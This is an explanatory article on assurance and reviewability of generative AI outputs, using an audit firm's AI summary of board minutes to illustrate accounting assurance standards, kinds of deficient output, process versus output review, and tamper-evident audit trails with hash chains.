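# Evidence-based AI assurance and the reviewability of generative AI outputs

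## AI assurance and the problem of checking generated work

AI assurance is the work of gathering and weighing evidence so that other people can have justified confidence in a stated claim about an AI system or its output. The claim might be that a diagnostic tool performs as well for women as for men, that a bank keeps proper records of how its staff use a chatbot, or that a particular summary of a contract leaves out nothing important. The field takes most of its vocabulary from accounting and systems engineering, and it is young. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes assurance for systems built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) as in its infancy.

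Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt, makes this work harder. Anyone can test a calculator on sums whose answers they already know, but a generated summary or memo has no ready answer to compare it with. Checking it means reading the source material, which the person who asked for it usually wanted to avoid.

### What accountants and engineers mean by assurance

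Accountants define assurance more exactly. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, gives the definition in its *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020), the UK text of an international standard. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner aims to obtain enough evidence of good enough quality to express a conclusion meant to raise the intended users' confidence in some piece of information.

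A company's published carbon emissions figure can show how the parts fit together. The company is the responsible party because it answers for the emissions. The rules for counting emissions are the criteria, and the published figure is the result of measuring the emissions against those rules. The practitioner is an outside accountant who examines the figure, using meter readings and fuel invoices as evidence. The intended users are the investors who will read the accountant's report. The conclusion is a written statement on whether the figure is free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to those investors.

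The definition requires the intended users to include someone other than the responsible party, so a developer that has satisfied itself that its own product works has not yet given anyone assurance. The definition also requires suitable criteria. Under the same international standard, which Malaysian accountants follow as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a practitioner must decide before accepting the work whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and whether the intended users will be able to see them. For example, "a good summary" fails that test, while "a summary that contains every borrowing decision above £1 million" comes much closer to passing.

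The standard also divides the strength of evidence into sufficiency, which is its quantity, and appropriateness, which is its quality. Fifty statements from one unreliable source are a lot of evidence, but of poor quality.

In engineering, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes the essential concepts of its vocabulary standard for systems and software assurance as claims about a system's properties and the argument and evidence that support them. Together these make up an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence and states what could defeat it. This approach focuses on the argument, whereas the accountants' definition focuses on an independent person who reaches a conclusion. ISO expects the standard's users to include the people who develop the system.

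### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance comes in two strengths, and accountants separate them by engagement risk: the risk that the practitioner expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information is in fact materially misstated. (The nearest equivalent for someone reviewing AI output is the miss rate, the share of deficient outputs that the reviewer accepts.)

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the figure is fairly stated". In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts more risk and gives a weaker, negative conclusion, such as "nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the figure is materially wrong".

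Limited and reasonable assurance also require different work. For limited assurance, the practitioner examines the areas where a misstatement is likely to arise and considers how the company prepared the information. If something suspicious turns up, the practitioner must investigate until the doubt is resolved. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must assess the risks of misstatement, evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls, and confirm that those controls exist by doing more than asking the staff who run them. If the practitioner's plan depends on the controls working, the practitioner must also gather evidence that they do.

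Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. Practitioners use professional judgement to decide what is "acceptably low" and, under limited assurance, whether users' confidence has risen by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, so the objection that an AI tool is imperfect applies to every audit as well.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

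People use "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" almost interchangeably. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the UK public sector, defines testing as generating evidence, evaluation as interpreting that evidence in context, and assurance as giving confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable. It also reserves "testing" for the whole system, including its data flows and user interface, and "evaluation" for the AI model inside it, though other writers are less strict. A benchmark score is therefore evidence that can be used for assurance. It becomes part of assurance when someone states the claim it is supposed to support and judges whether it does.

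An audit of a company's accounts is an assurance engagement with its own set of standards. In discussions of AI, "audit" is used much more loosely and can cover almost any examination by an outsider. Certification ends with a decision that something meets the requirements for a given use. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the technical teams of audit firms, covers the firms' own certification of the AI tools their auditors use. The FRC explains that a firm certifies a tool in the context of a use case, and may need to certify it again if the firm changes a component or puts the tool to a materially different use. For example, a certificate for summarising minutes does not cover finding leases in contracts.

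Plenty of useful professional work falls outside assurance altogether. Consulting does, and so does preparing a tax return without expressing a conclusion on it.

### A year of board minutes

An auditor is starting the yearly audit of a manufacturing company. Auditors often read a client's board minutes to learn where the accounts might be wrong. The minutes of this client's twelve board meetings run to 240 pages. The audit firm's AI tool has summarized them in four pages, and the auditor must decide whether to rely on the summary.

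The case adapts an illustration in the FRC guidance (the company and page counts are invented). The FRC's hypothetical tool first splits the minutes into passages and gives each a stable identifier. A language model then summarises each meeting separately, searches all the meetings together for themes that emerge only over the whole period, and merges the results into one summary. Specialists at the firm have written the prompts in advance, instructing the model to include a matter when its relevance is uncertain and to cite the identifier of the passage behind each part of the summary.

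In the FRC's version, the auditor still reads the minutes, and the summary helps direct their attention and may reveal something they would have missed. The hypothetical firm considered a lighter review, in which nobody reads the minutes, but decided it was too uncertain whether current models could be consistent enough. The example is most useful for examining the harder question of whether an auditor could ever rely on the summary without reading all 240 pages.

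The accountants' terms only partly fit this case. The minutes are the thing described, the summary is the information about them, and the criteria are whatever makes a matter relevant to the audit. But the auditor both weighs the evidence and uses the result, and no one would write a formal assurance report on four pages of notes. The auditor is better described as a reviewer, the person or system that decides whether to accept an output, reject it or escalate it to someone else.

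### System, process and output

An assurance claim is a statement that can be true or false, with its scope and conditions given. Around the board minutes there are at least three such claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- About the system: on minutes from UK companies, the tool produces a summary with no serious deficiency at least 95% of the time.
- About the process: the firm's auditors use only the approved prompts, and they check the cited passages before relying on a summary.
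- About the output: this four-page summary contains everything in these minutes that bears on the risk of misstatement.

Suppose the firm tests the tool on 100 sets of minutes, and specialists find a serious deficiency in three of the summaries. This is decent evidence for the claim about the system, though with a sample of 100 the true failure rate could be somewhat above 5%. For the summary on the auditor's desk, the test gives only a starting estimate of roughly a 3% chance that something is seriously wrong, and only if this client's minutes resemble those in the test. The auditor can't tell from the test result whether this summary is one of the deficient ones. If the tool has left out a threatened lawsuit, the auditor's risk assessment will be wrong even though the 97% success rate is accurate.

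A test with no failures would not rule out serious errors in later use. A tool that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of passing all 100 independent tests. A firm that then used it on 1,000 audits should expect about 30 seriously deficient summaries.

Evidence about the system can still be useful. If a 3% chance of a bad summary is tolerable for the intended use, the test result may be all the auditor needs. In the FRC's illustration, the tool can be certified without perfect accuracy because the auditor will read the minutes anyway. The FRC adds that the tolerance for errors would otherwise have been lower.

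Evidence about the process has a similar limit, because an auditor can follow every step of the firm's method and still miss an error. People can also misuse a faultless output. The FRC gives the example of a tool that searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the full contracts may never look for the other obligations in them.

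### How a language model writes, and why that makes checking hard

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. The model takes in the prompt, any documents supplied with it and whatever it has written so far, and from these it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In symbols, the probability of a whole text x₁ … xₙ given a prompt c is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

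P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

No term in this expression represents whether the text is true. Training and good source material make true continuations more likely, often much more likely, but they do so by changing the same probabilities. After "the board approved a loan of £", the model might give most of the probability to "4 million", which is in the minutes, and a little to "6 million", which isn't. The sentence reads equally well whichever figure the software picks.

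A junior colleague who hasn't understood a set of minutes tends to write vaguely or ask a question, and reviewers rely on that cue. They lose it when a generative AI tool does the work. In the FRC's illustration, the firm has to warn its staff that the tool tends to sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong.

Because of the randomness, two runs on the same minutes can produce different summaries, and an auditor who checks one learns little about the other. Designers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but a more consistent model can still make the same mistake each time. A generated sentence also carries no record of which passage it depended on. Designers can instruct the model to cite its sources, as in the minutes tool, but the model generates the citation in the same way as the sentence, so a person or another tool still has to check it.

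The FRC traces bad output to four limitations of language models: they reproduce statistical patterns without true understanding, depend on their training data, have finite capacity, and can consider only a limited amount of text at once (the context window). Many researchers would dispute the point about understanding, but the output would be hard to check either way. A system that understood the minutes could still leave something out, and nothing in the output would show the auditor that it was missing.

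### Five kinds of deficient output

A deficient output is one that is unfit for its intended use. The FRC sorts the deficiencies of language models into five kinds, which look like this in the summary of the minutes:

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Information that the model has fabricated | The summary contains a cyber attack in July. The minutes contain no such event. |
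| Omission | The absence of information that should be there | A customer's threat to sue, in the March minutes, is missing from the summary. |
| Distortion | A misrepresentation of meaning, emphasis or implications | The board discussed closing a factory. In the summary, the board decided to close it. |
| Faulty reasoning | An unsupported or illogical argument or conclusion | A rise in sales appears as proof that the company has no shortage of cash. |
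| Inconsistency | A conflict within the output, or an unjustified conflict with earlier outputs | The same loan is £4 million on page 1 and £6 million on page 3. |

This classification does not show how often each kind occurs in real audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) presents the guidance as a codification of good practice, not as a response to known failures. The kinds also overlap. If the board approved a loan "subject to the bank's consent" and the summary leaves out those five words, that is both an omission and a distortion of what the board did.

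Whether something counts as a deficiency depends on the use. A summary can safely omit the board's choice of caterer if it is for the auditor, but perhaps not if it is for the office manager. Accountants define misstatement in much the same way, including omissions and measuring them against the criteria for the engagement.

The five kinds of error in the four-page summary vary in how easy they are for the auditor to find. Anyone who reads both pages can see a conflict between page 1 and page 3, and a careful reader can often spot a bad inference from the summary alone. To catch a distortion, the auditor has to open the relevant passage of the minutes. A hallucination is quick to check if it cites a passage that doesn't support it, but if it has no citation, the auditor has to search the minutes. An omission is the hardest to find because the summary contains no suspicious sentence or citation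 to check. Unless the auditor already knows about the customer's threat to sue, or has some other record of what the March meeting covered, they have to read the minutes to discover that the summary left it out.

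## What it means for work to be reviewable

Process reviewability is the degree to which records let an outsider examine how people commissioned, produced and used a piece of work. Output reviewability is the degree to which the evidence supplied lets a given reviewer decide reliably whether an output is acceptable. Work often has one without the other. For example, an audit firm could keep excellent records of how its tool summarized a company's board minutes, and the auditor could still have no way of telling that the summary omits a customer's threat to sue.

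### Reviewing a process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the idea of a reviewable process from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. When someone challenges a decision, the court usually examines how the body reached it rather than whether it was right (the merits). The decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on factual errors, and must not appear biased. A decision-maker named in law can take advice but can't delegate the whole decision. Decision-makers have no general duty to give reasons.

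A court can apply many of these rules to an automated decision without understanding the model behind it. Suppose a council uses a model to rank applicants for housing. To find out whether the council took something irrelevant into account, a court can look at which factors the designers selected, which data they trained the model on, what staff entered about this applicant, and which results an official relied on. The court can do this only if someone kept the records, so Cobbe and colleagues build reviewability out of record-keeping. They divide the life of an automated decision into four stages, which the right-hand column applies to the minutes tool:

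| Stage | Steps | What an outsider might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why did the firm want summaries, and what risks did it foresee? |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | On what kinds of minutes did specialists test the tool? |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Which minutes did the auditor load, and what did the auditor do with the summary? |
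| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who has examined the firm's use of the tool, and what did they find? |

Cobbe and colleagues wrote about decisions that affect people or organisations, though they consider the approach relevant to algorithmic systems in general. The approach fits the minutes tool, except that a firm that buys in a language model will have few records of how the supplier trained it. Most of the firm's evidence for the model-building stage will therefore come from its own tests.

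Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what actually happens when people use a system, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. A firm's manual may require auditors to open every cited passage, but it is not evidence that a particular auditor opened any of them.

The framework sets four conditions on the information. It must be relevant to those who have to give an account and those entitled to one. It must be accurate, which includes being complete and representative. It must be proportionate to the degree of transparency the situation calls for. It must also be comprehensible to the people who receive it.

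These conditions both require disclosure and limit it. Cobbe and colleagues draw on what Stohl and colleagues call the transparency paradox, in which too much visibility makes things harder to see. A firm that answers a regulator's question with 400,000 log entries has hidden the answer, whether it meant to (strategic opacity) or didn't think about what the regulator needed (inadvertent opacity). Recording everything also creates privacy risks, because the records may reveal a lot about the people they concern. But an incomplete record that shows a problem at one stage can lead an investigator to blame the wrong part of the process.

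Auditors already work under a similar test for their own files. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), usually called ISA 230, requires documentation that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand it. This reader must be able to understand:

- the nature, timing and extent of the audit procedures;
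- the results of those procedures and the evidence obtained;
- the significant matters that arose, the conclusions on them, and the significant professional judgements behind those conclusions.

The standard also defines this reader as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the applicable standards and law, the client's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. A shareholder doesn't need to be able to follow the file, but a reader with this background must be able to, even if they had no involvement in the audit. An auditor's spoken explanations can clarify the file but can't support the work on their own. If the auditor found information that conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must show how the auditor dealt with it.

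ISA 230 is more definite than the four conditions because it specifies who must be able to understand the file. It is also proportionate, since it doesn't require auditors to document every matter they consider or every judgement they make, which would be impracticable. But it tests only whether the work can be understood, so a file would pass even if the auditor had relied on a summary that omitted the lawsuit, as long as an inspector could understand exactly how that happened.

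Cobbe and colleagues left the format of records to later work. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes a standard for the record of a single decision. The record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, see what the outcome may be relied on for, repeat the decision (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. A wrong decision can still have a sufficient record, which Brandes counts as a strength because the record lets a reviewer find the error.

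### Reviewing an output

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines reviewability differently. It studies patches (sets of changes to a program) that AI coding agents produced. A patch is correct if it passes official tests that neither the agent nor the reviewer can see. Reviewability is about whether the evidence lets the reviewer judge the patch reliably. The paper assesses the evidence and the reviewer as a pair, by how well the reviewer's decisions match the test results.

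Written out, the reviewer R reads the evidence E about an output and decides to accept, to reject, or to remain uncertain. The output itself is either acceptable or deficient. Three rates then describe the match:

catch rate = P(R rejects | the output is deficient)

miss rate = P(R accepts | the output is deficient)

over-rejection rate = P(R rejects | the output is acceptable)

The catch and miss rates can add up to less than 1 because the reviewer may stay uncertain. Neither the catch rate nor the over-rejection rate is informative alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything is useless despite having a perfect catch rate.

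Suppose an auditor reviews 100 summaries, 50 of them deficient (all figures here are invented). With only the summaries, the auditor rejects 10 of the deficient ones and 2 of the good ones, a catch rate of 20% and an over-rejection rate of 4%. With the full meeting minutes and a day for each summary, the same auditor rejects 46 of the deficient ones and still only 2 of the good ones, which raises the catch rate to 92%. The summaries and the auditor's skill are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from having the minutes and the time to check them.

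Rates describe many reviews, so calling a single summary reviewable is shorthand. It means that this reviewer, with this evidence, would probably have accepted the summary if it was sound and rejected it if it wasn't. An auditor who accepts everything will be right about a sound summary, but would also have accepted one that left out the lawsuit.

### Reviewable by whom, for what, and in how long

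Whether an output is reviewable therefore depends on who will review it. Suppose the March minutes record that a customer "reserved its rights". A litigation lawyer would recognise a possible claim, but a trainee auditor might miss it. A link to that passage may be all the evidence the lawyer needs but almost no help to the trainee.

Whether work is reviewable depends as much on the question as on the reviewer. With a link to the relevant passage, the auditor can check in a minute whether the £4 million loan figure is right. But links to the passages the summary used, however many there are, are the wrong kind of evidence for checking whether it left anything out.

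The description of the reviewer has to include the time available, although time isn't a separate term in Guo and colleagues' definition. Reading 240 pages at two minutes a page takes eight hours. An auditor with a free day can check the summary against the minutes quite reliably, but the same auditor can't do so in the twenty minutes before a client meeting, even with the same documents.

A usable assurance claim about reviewability therefore has to be specific enough to test, unlike "The tool's outputs are reviewable." For example, a tester could check the claim that "an audit senior with one hour, the summary and the cited passages can reliably tell whether the figures in the summary are right."

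Professional reviewers seem to adjust what they count as enough evidence. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners matched questions about approving human-authored and AI-authored code. For AI-authored code, 61.1% said they required more evidence. Mentally working through critical cases counted as sufficient evidence for 55.2% when an AI had written the code, compared with 28.5% when a person had. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block approval of AI-authored code, compared with 19.4% for human-authored code.

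These are reports of what reviewers demand, and stricter demands don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who labelled code revisions as human or AI work and asked 385 developers whether to accept them. The label had no statistically supported effect. Output reviewability depends on whether reviewers' decisions turn out to be right, rather than on whether reviewers feel they have seen enough.

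### Five properties that people confuse with reviewability

Several neighbouring terms describe good qualities that a summary can have while remaining hard to review.

| Property | The summary has it when | Why the auditor may still be stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | It is fit for its intended use. | The auditor may have nothing that shows this. |
| Explainability | Someone can describe how the model arrived at it. | A true account of how the model chose its words leaves open whether the minutes support them. |
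| Traceability | The auditor can follow each statement back to a passage. | An omitted matter has no statement to follow. |
| Reproducibility | Running the tool again gives the same result. | The tool can make the same mistake twice. |
| Transparency | The firm discloses how the tool produced it. | The disclosure may be irrelevant, or too long to use. |

Explainability probably causes the most confusion, because so much research has gone into explaining models. Cobbe and colleagues criticize this research mainly because problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or in their assumptions about it. If the auditor mistakenly loads eleven sets of minutes instead of twelve, a list of the files would reveal the error, but even a perfect explanation of the model's computation would not. Such explanations are also hard to produce for large models. *Administrative Law's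 Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in American government, says that an AI system's reasons, if they exist anywhere, are in patterns of activation that people can't yet interpret. It calls for a new kind of record that would make decisions reviewable anyway.

The list of files also shows how the two notions of reviewability connect. It is a record of the process, but an auditor can also use it as evidence about the output, to check whether the summary covers the whole year. Most process records don't help in this way. The contract with the software supplier might matter a great deal to a regulator, but it won't help someone find a missing lawsuit. Some outputs can be checked without any process records. If the tool produces a table of borrowings with a total, anyone with a calculator can check the addition without knowing how the tool works.

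*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) provides good evidence on reproducibility. Yorke used the language model GPT-4o, set up in eight reasonable ways, to sort 1,200 questions from Prime Minister's Questions in the UK Parliament into 21 policy topics, then compared the results with labels from human coders. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but it differed from the human one.

The main set-up matched the human coders on 69.6% of all the questions, and on 79.0% of those where all eight set-ups agreed. A reviewer who sees the same answer from all eight therefore has reason to be somewhat more confident in it, but that answer would still differ from the human coders' about one time in five. Even when Yorke ran the main set-up five times with nothing changed, 5.42% of the questions received a different label at least once.

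### Five hard cases

An output can be correct even though nobody can check it. Suppose an AI tool summarises a recording of a board meeting without error, and the company then deletes the recording under its retention policy. No minutes exist, and the directors remember little. The summary's output reviewability is close to zero, because no reviewer could distinguish it from an equally fluent summary containing an invented decision.

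An auditor who refuses to rely on this summary has over-rejected a good output by Guo and colleagues' measure. That seems harsh, because the auditor did what the profession expects. Whether the summary is acceptable should depend on its intended use. If that use requires support that another person can examine, as audit evidence does, an unsupported summary is unfit even when it is true. If the auditor only wanted ideas for questions to ask the directors, the summary would be fine. Where it is unclear whether the use requires such support, "uncertain" is the right decision.

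A wrong output can be highly reviewable, at least for an error that is obvious. The conflicting loan figures on pages 1 and 3 are enough for the auditor to reject the summary without opening the minutes, though the auditor doesn't learn which figure is right or whether the other two pages are any better.

Whether an error is obvious can depend entirely on what evidence the reviewer has. Guo and colleagues give the example of a patch for Django, a widely used Python web framework. The task was to make a search function reject any setting other than True or False. The agent added a check for this and a test, and the patch looks right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the function still accepts 1. A reviewer could easily miss this when reading the patch alone, but would almost certainly see that the patch is wrong if they also had the result of an official test that it fails.

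A complete log can be too long to review. If a tool keeps every prompt, passage and draft, the log for one summary might run to 5,000 pages. Because nothing is missing, the log may be accurate in Cobbe and colleagues' sense, but it is neither proportionate nor comprehensible to an auditor who has an hour. More text doesn't reliably help AI reviewers either. Guo and colleagues tested six, and none struck its best balance between catching problems and over-rejecting when given an agent's full working record.

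A long log can still be reviewable for a narrow question. Someone who wants to know whether the tool processed the March minutes can find out in seconds by searching for them. For broader questions, the reviewer needs a guide to the log, similar to the summary ISA 230 suggests for large audits, which lists the significant matters with cross-references to the supporting papers. But if an AI tool writes that guide, the reviewer has another generated summary that may leave things out.

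A summary can be accurate and still leave out the decisive fact. Suppose every citation in a summary leads to the right passage, but the summary omits a customer's threat to sue. An auditor could grow more confident with each citation checked, even though the claim that matters, that the summary contains everything relevant, is false. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), on the use of AI in public administration, argues that auditing only the sources cited in an output reveals little about what the system ignored or screened out. It proposes keeping a record of what the system searched, which items it considered, and which it dropped.

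For the minutes, such a record might list every passage that contributed nothing to the summary. The list would be long, since a four-page summary can't use much of 240 pages. But the auditor could search it for words like "claim" and "solicitor", which the citations don't allow. That search could still miss a relevant passage with different wording, such as "reserved its rights".

Experts can disagree on a professional judgement. For example, the tool might conclude from the minutes that the loss of a large customer doesn't threaten the company's survival over the next year. Two experienced audit partners might read the same minutes and disagree about whether that conclusion is right. Guo and colleagues' definition compares decisions with the truth, but there may be no settled truth in this case.

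One response is to have a panel of experts vote and treat the majority view as the answer. The rates can then be computed, but they measure agreement with that panel. Yorke uses "correctness" to mean agreement with the human coders' labels, and adds that such agreement doesn't by itself make the labels valid for a given use.

A narrower question is often better. The partners can disagree about the company's survival and still agree on whether the tool got the cash balance right, whether it dealt with the bank's warning in the October minutes, and whether a competent auditor could defend its conclusion. Reviewers can answer the factual parts reliably. For the rest, they need a record of the judgement and the reasons against it. In a small example from Brandes, two of three people vote to label an item in a dataset as a medical device. The record includes the dissenting vote, the policy criterion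 that decided the matter, and a warning that the label doesn't establish that the product is a regulated medical device. A later reader who disagrees with the decision can see exactly what was decided and on what basis.

### Is it enough to review the process?

When the output is hard to judge, it is tempting to stop at the process. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Reviewers often can't tell directly whether an output is right, because they would have to redo the work or because experts disagree.
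2. Reviewers can tell from records whether people produced the output by a suitable process.
3. A suitable process seldom produces a deficient output.
4. If deficient outputs are rare enough for the intended use, a reviewer is justified in accepting one without checking it.

Therefore, reviewing the process is enough.

Cobbe and colleagues don't go this far. They present reviewability as a support for other forms of accountability and warn that even useful transparency achieves little without real powers of control. But a firm under pressure to save time could easily reason this way about its AI tools.

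The last premise seems right, and it matches how professionals treat most risks. The first premise is true of the completeness of the summary, but not of a sum or a quotation. The middle of the argument is weaker because "suitable" can mean two things. If it means that the process follows the firm's approved method, good records can show that people followed the method, but someone still has to find out how often it fails. If it means that the process seldom fails, the third premise is true by definition, but the records of a single job can't show that the process was suitable. The argument works only with separate evidence about how often the method fails.

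The records also have to be true. Brandes points out that a procedure that checks only the record will give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to inspect the items the record cites, or find a second record from someone the decision-maker doesn't control. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for algorithmic systems and found evidence of employees resisting it. According to Brandes, some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

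A deeper objection to borrowing from law is that a court can confine itself to process because someone else is responsible for the merits. Parliament gave the housing decision to the council, and the court's job is to see that the council made it lawfully. American courts also use an agency's record to test whether the agency met the requirements of rationality, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, but even then they do not ask what they would have decided themselves. A professional who signs the work is in the council's position. An auditor who gives an opinion on the accounts answers for whether the opinion is right, and a doctor who signs a discharge letter answers for the dose in it. If the auditor examines only the process, the AI tool has in effect decided what matters in the minutes, and nobody who answers for the result has considered that question. Administrative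 law itself forbids this, since a named decision-maker may take advice but may not hand over the decision.

The best reply is that professionals have long answered for work they didn't check in full. An audit partner signs the opinion without repeating every test the team performed, relying instead on the team's training, supervision and a review of the file, all of which are evidence about process. Auditors also rely on their clients' internal controls if they have tested them. Responsibility for the merits determines who bears the consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't require that person to inspect everything, which would be impractical in an audit.

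This reply succeeds, but it depends on a competent person in the audit team having read the documents and formed a view of them, which may not happen when AI is used. If nobody reads the 240 pages, the partner has no such view to rely on, and the firm needs a substitute. It could test the tool on similar minutes, estimate how often the tool leaves out something serious, and show that the rest of the audit would probably catch such an omission, for instance because the team also asks the client's lawyers about any claims. An auditor with that evidence might reasonably sign without reading the minutes, but would still be responsible if this summary left out something serious.

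## Records of how an output was made

Suppose the customer sues in November, and an inspector asks the audit firm why its file doesn't mention the threat recorded in the March minutes. By then the firm has rewritten its prompts, the supplier has replaced the language model, and the auditor remembers little about the summary. The inspector therefore depends on the audit trail, the time-ordered record of the events, inputs, versions and decisions behind an output.

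### What a later reader needs

The summary could have omitted the threat for many reasons, each of which would show up in a different part of the record.

| What the firm keeps | Question it answers | What the inspector might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and system instructions (standing instructions that the tool adds to every prompt) | What did people ask the tool to do? | A new template no longer told the model to include doubtful matters. |
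| Model and version | Which model wrote the text? | The supplier had switched the firm to a smaller model that week. |
| Settings | How much randomness and length did the firm allow? | A length limit cut off the end of the summary for March. |
| Retrieved documents | What material did the model have? | The search step never passed on the relevant passage. |
| Tool calls | What did the model ask other software to do, and what came back? | A request for the March file failed, and the tool carried on without it. |
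| Intermediate outputs | At which step did the error enter? | The summary for March included the threat, but the merging step lost it. |
| Human edits | Which words did a person change? | A trainee deleted the sentence to save space. |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons | Who accepted the summary, and why? | The auditor thought a colleague had read the minutes. |

All eight explanations are consistent with the same four-page summary, so the inspector can't tell them apart by reading it. They also call for different remedies; for example, training the staff won't help if a file failed to load.

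Recording a model's name is often not enough to identify the version used, because cloud providers may put a new version behind the same name (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, therefore give their log separate fields for the model requested and the model that ran. Both work for JFrog, a software company, and they describe a design but do not report it in operation. Even a careful user may be unable to identify the exact version. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, disclose that they had no public identifier for the precise version of the OpenAI model they used to help prepare their paper.

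For retrieved documents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the passages, the documents they came from, their similarity scores and the access filter in force. An embedding model turns passages into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. The record should also identify this model, because scores from different embedding models aren't comparable.

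*GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for researchers who use generative AI in literature reviews, recommends recording the tool name, arguments and result of each tool call, along with the order of the calls. Without the results, an inspector would see that the tool requested a file but not that the request failed.

Edits are easiest to follow if the firm keeps each version separately. The prototype in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026), which helps people write software requirements, stores each model's output, the user's selections and edits, and the final text. If the audit firm kept only the final text, nobody could tell whether the tool or the trainee had left out the lawsuit.

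### An architecture for audit trails

Organisations often have much of this information already, scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a shared system that collects it. Their design has three layers, which work as follows when the audit firm changes its prompt template in February:

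1. **Capture.** Small pieces of software called emitters sit inside the tools the firm already uses. When an engineer installs the new template, an emitter creates an event with the template's identifier and the other settings. The manager who approves the change fills in a short form, which creates another event with the manager's name, reasons and any conditions. Staff use similar forms to record waivers of a control and formal statements, for example that an evaluation is complete.
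2. **Store.** The system adds both events to the end of a log that it allows nobody to edit. Each event has an identifier, a time, the system and person involved, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a field for details. It also has two fingerprints that link it to the event before it.
3. **Use.** The inspector checks that the links are intact, filters the log by deployment and reads the events in order. If the template went live on 3 February and the manager approved it on 10 February, the inspector has found a week of unapproved use. The inspector can then export those entries, and the system can log the export too.

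Engineering logs often omit who approved a change and why, so the main addition in this audit trail design is to record human decisions in the same timeline as technical events. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that implements part of the design, showing that engineers can add such a trail to common tools. They leave how auditors and regulators would use one to future studies.

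The design is better for reconstructing the state of a system than a particular output. For each request, the library records fingerprints of the request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. The full text belongs in separate logs with stricter access. The inspector could use the trail to tell which template was live in March, but would need the other logs to see what the model received.

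The trail also shows the order of events but not their causes. If omissions became more common after February, the firm would have to test the old and new templates on the same minutes to find out whether the new one caused the increase.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on that entry and the previous code, so a change to one entry affects every later code.

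A toy hash function shows this. Each entry's code is the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet (A = 1, B = 2 and so on) plus three times the previous code, starting from 0. Suppose the tool drafts a summary, a reviewer rejects it, and someone puts it in the audit file anyway. Later, somebody changes REJECT to ACCEPT to hide the mistake.

| Entry | Original log | Code | Altered log | Recomputed code |
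|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DRAFT | 49 + 3 × 0 = 49 | DRAFT | 49 + 3 × 0 = 49 |
| 2 | REJECT | 61 + 3 × 49 = 208 | ACCEPT | 48 + 3 × 49 = 195 |
| 3 | FILE | 32 + 3 × 208 = 656 | FILE | 32 + 3 × 195 = 617 |

If the culprit changes only the word, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 195 for entry 2, while the log still contains 208. If the culprit also replaces 208 with 195, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the stored code of 656 no longer matches the recalculated one.

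The toy function is easy to defeat, since replacing REJECT with any other word whose letters add up to 61 gives the same code. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. Their first entry starts from the fixed word "GENESIS" instead of 0, and a checking program reports the position of the first mismatch.

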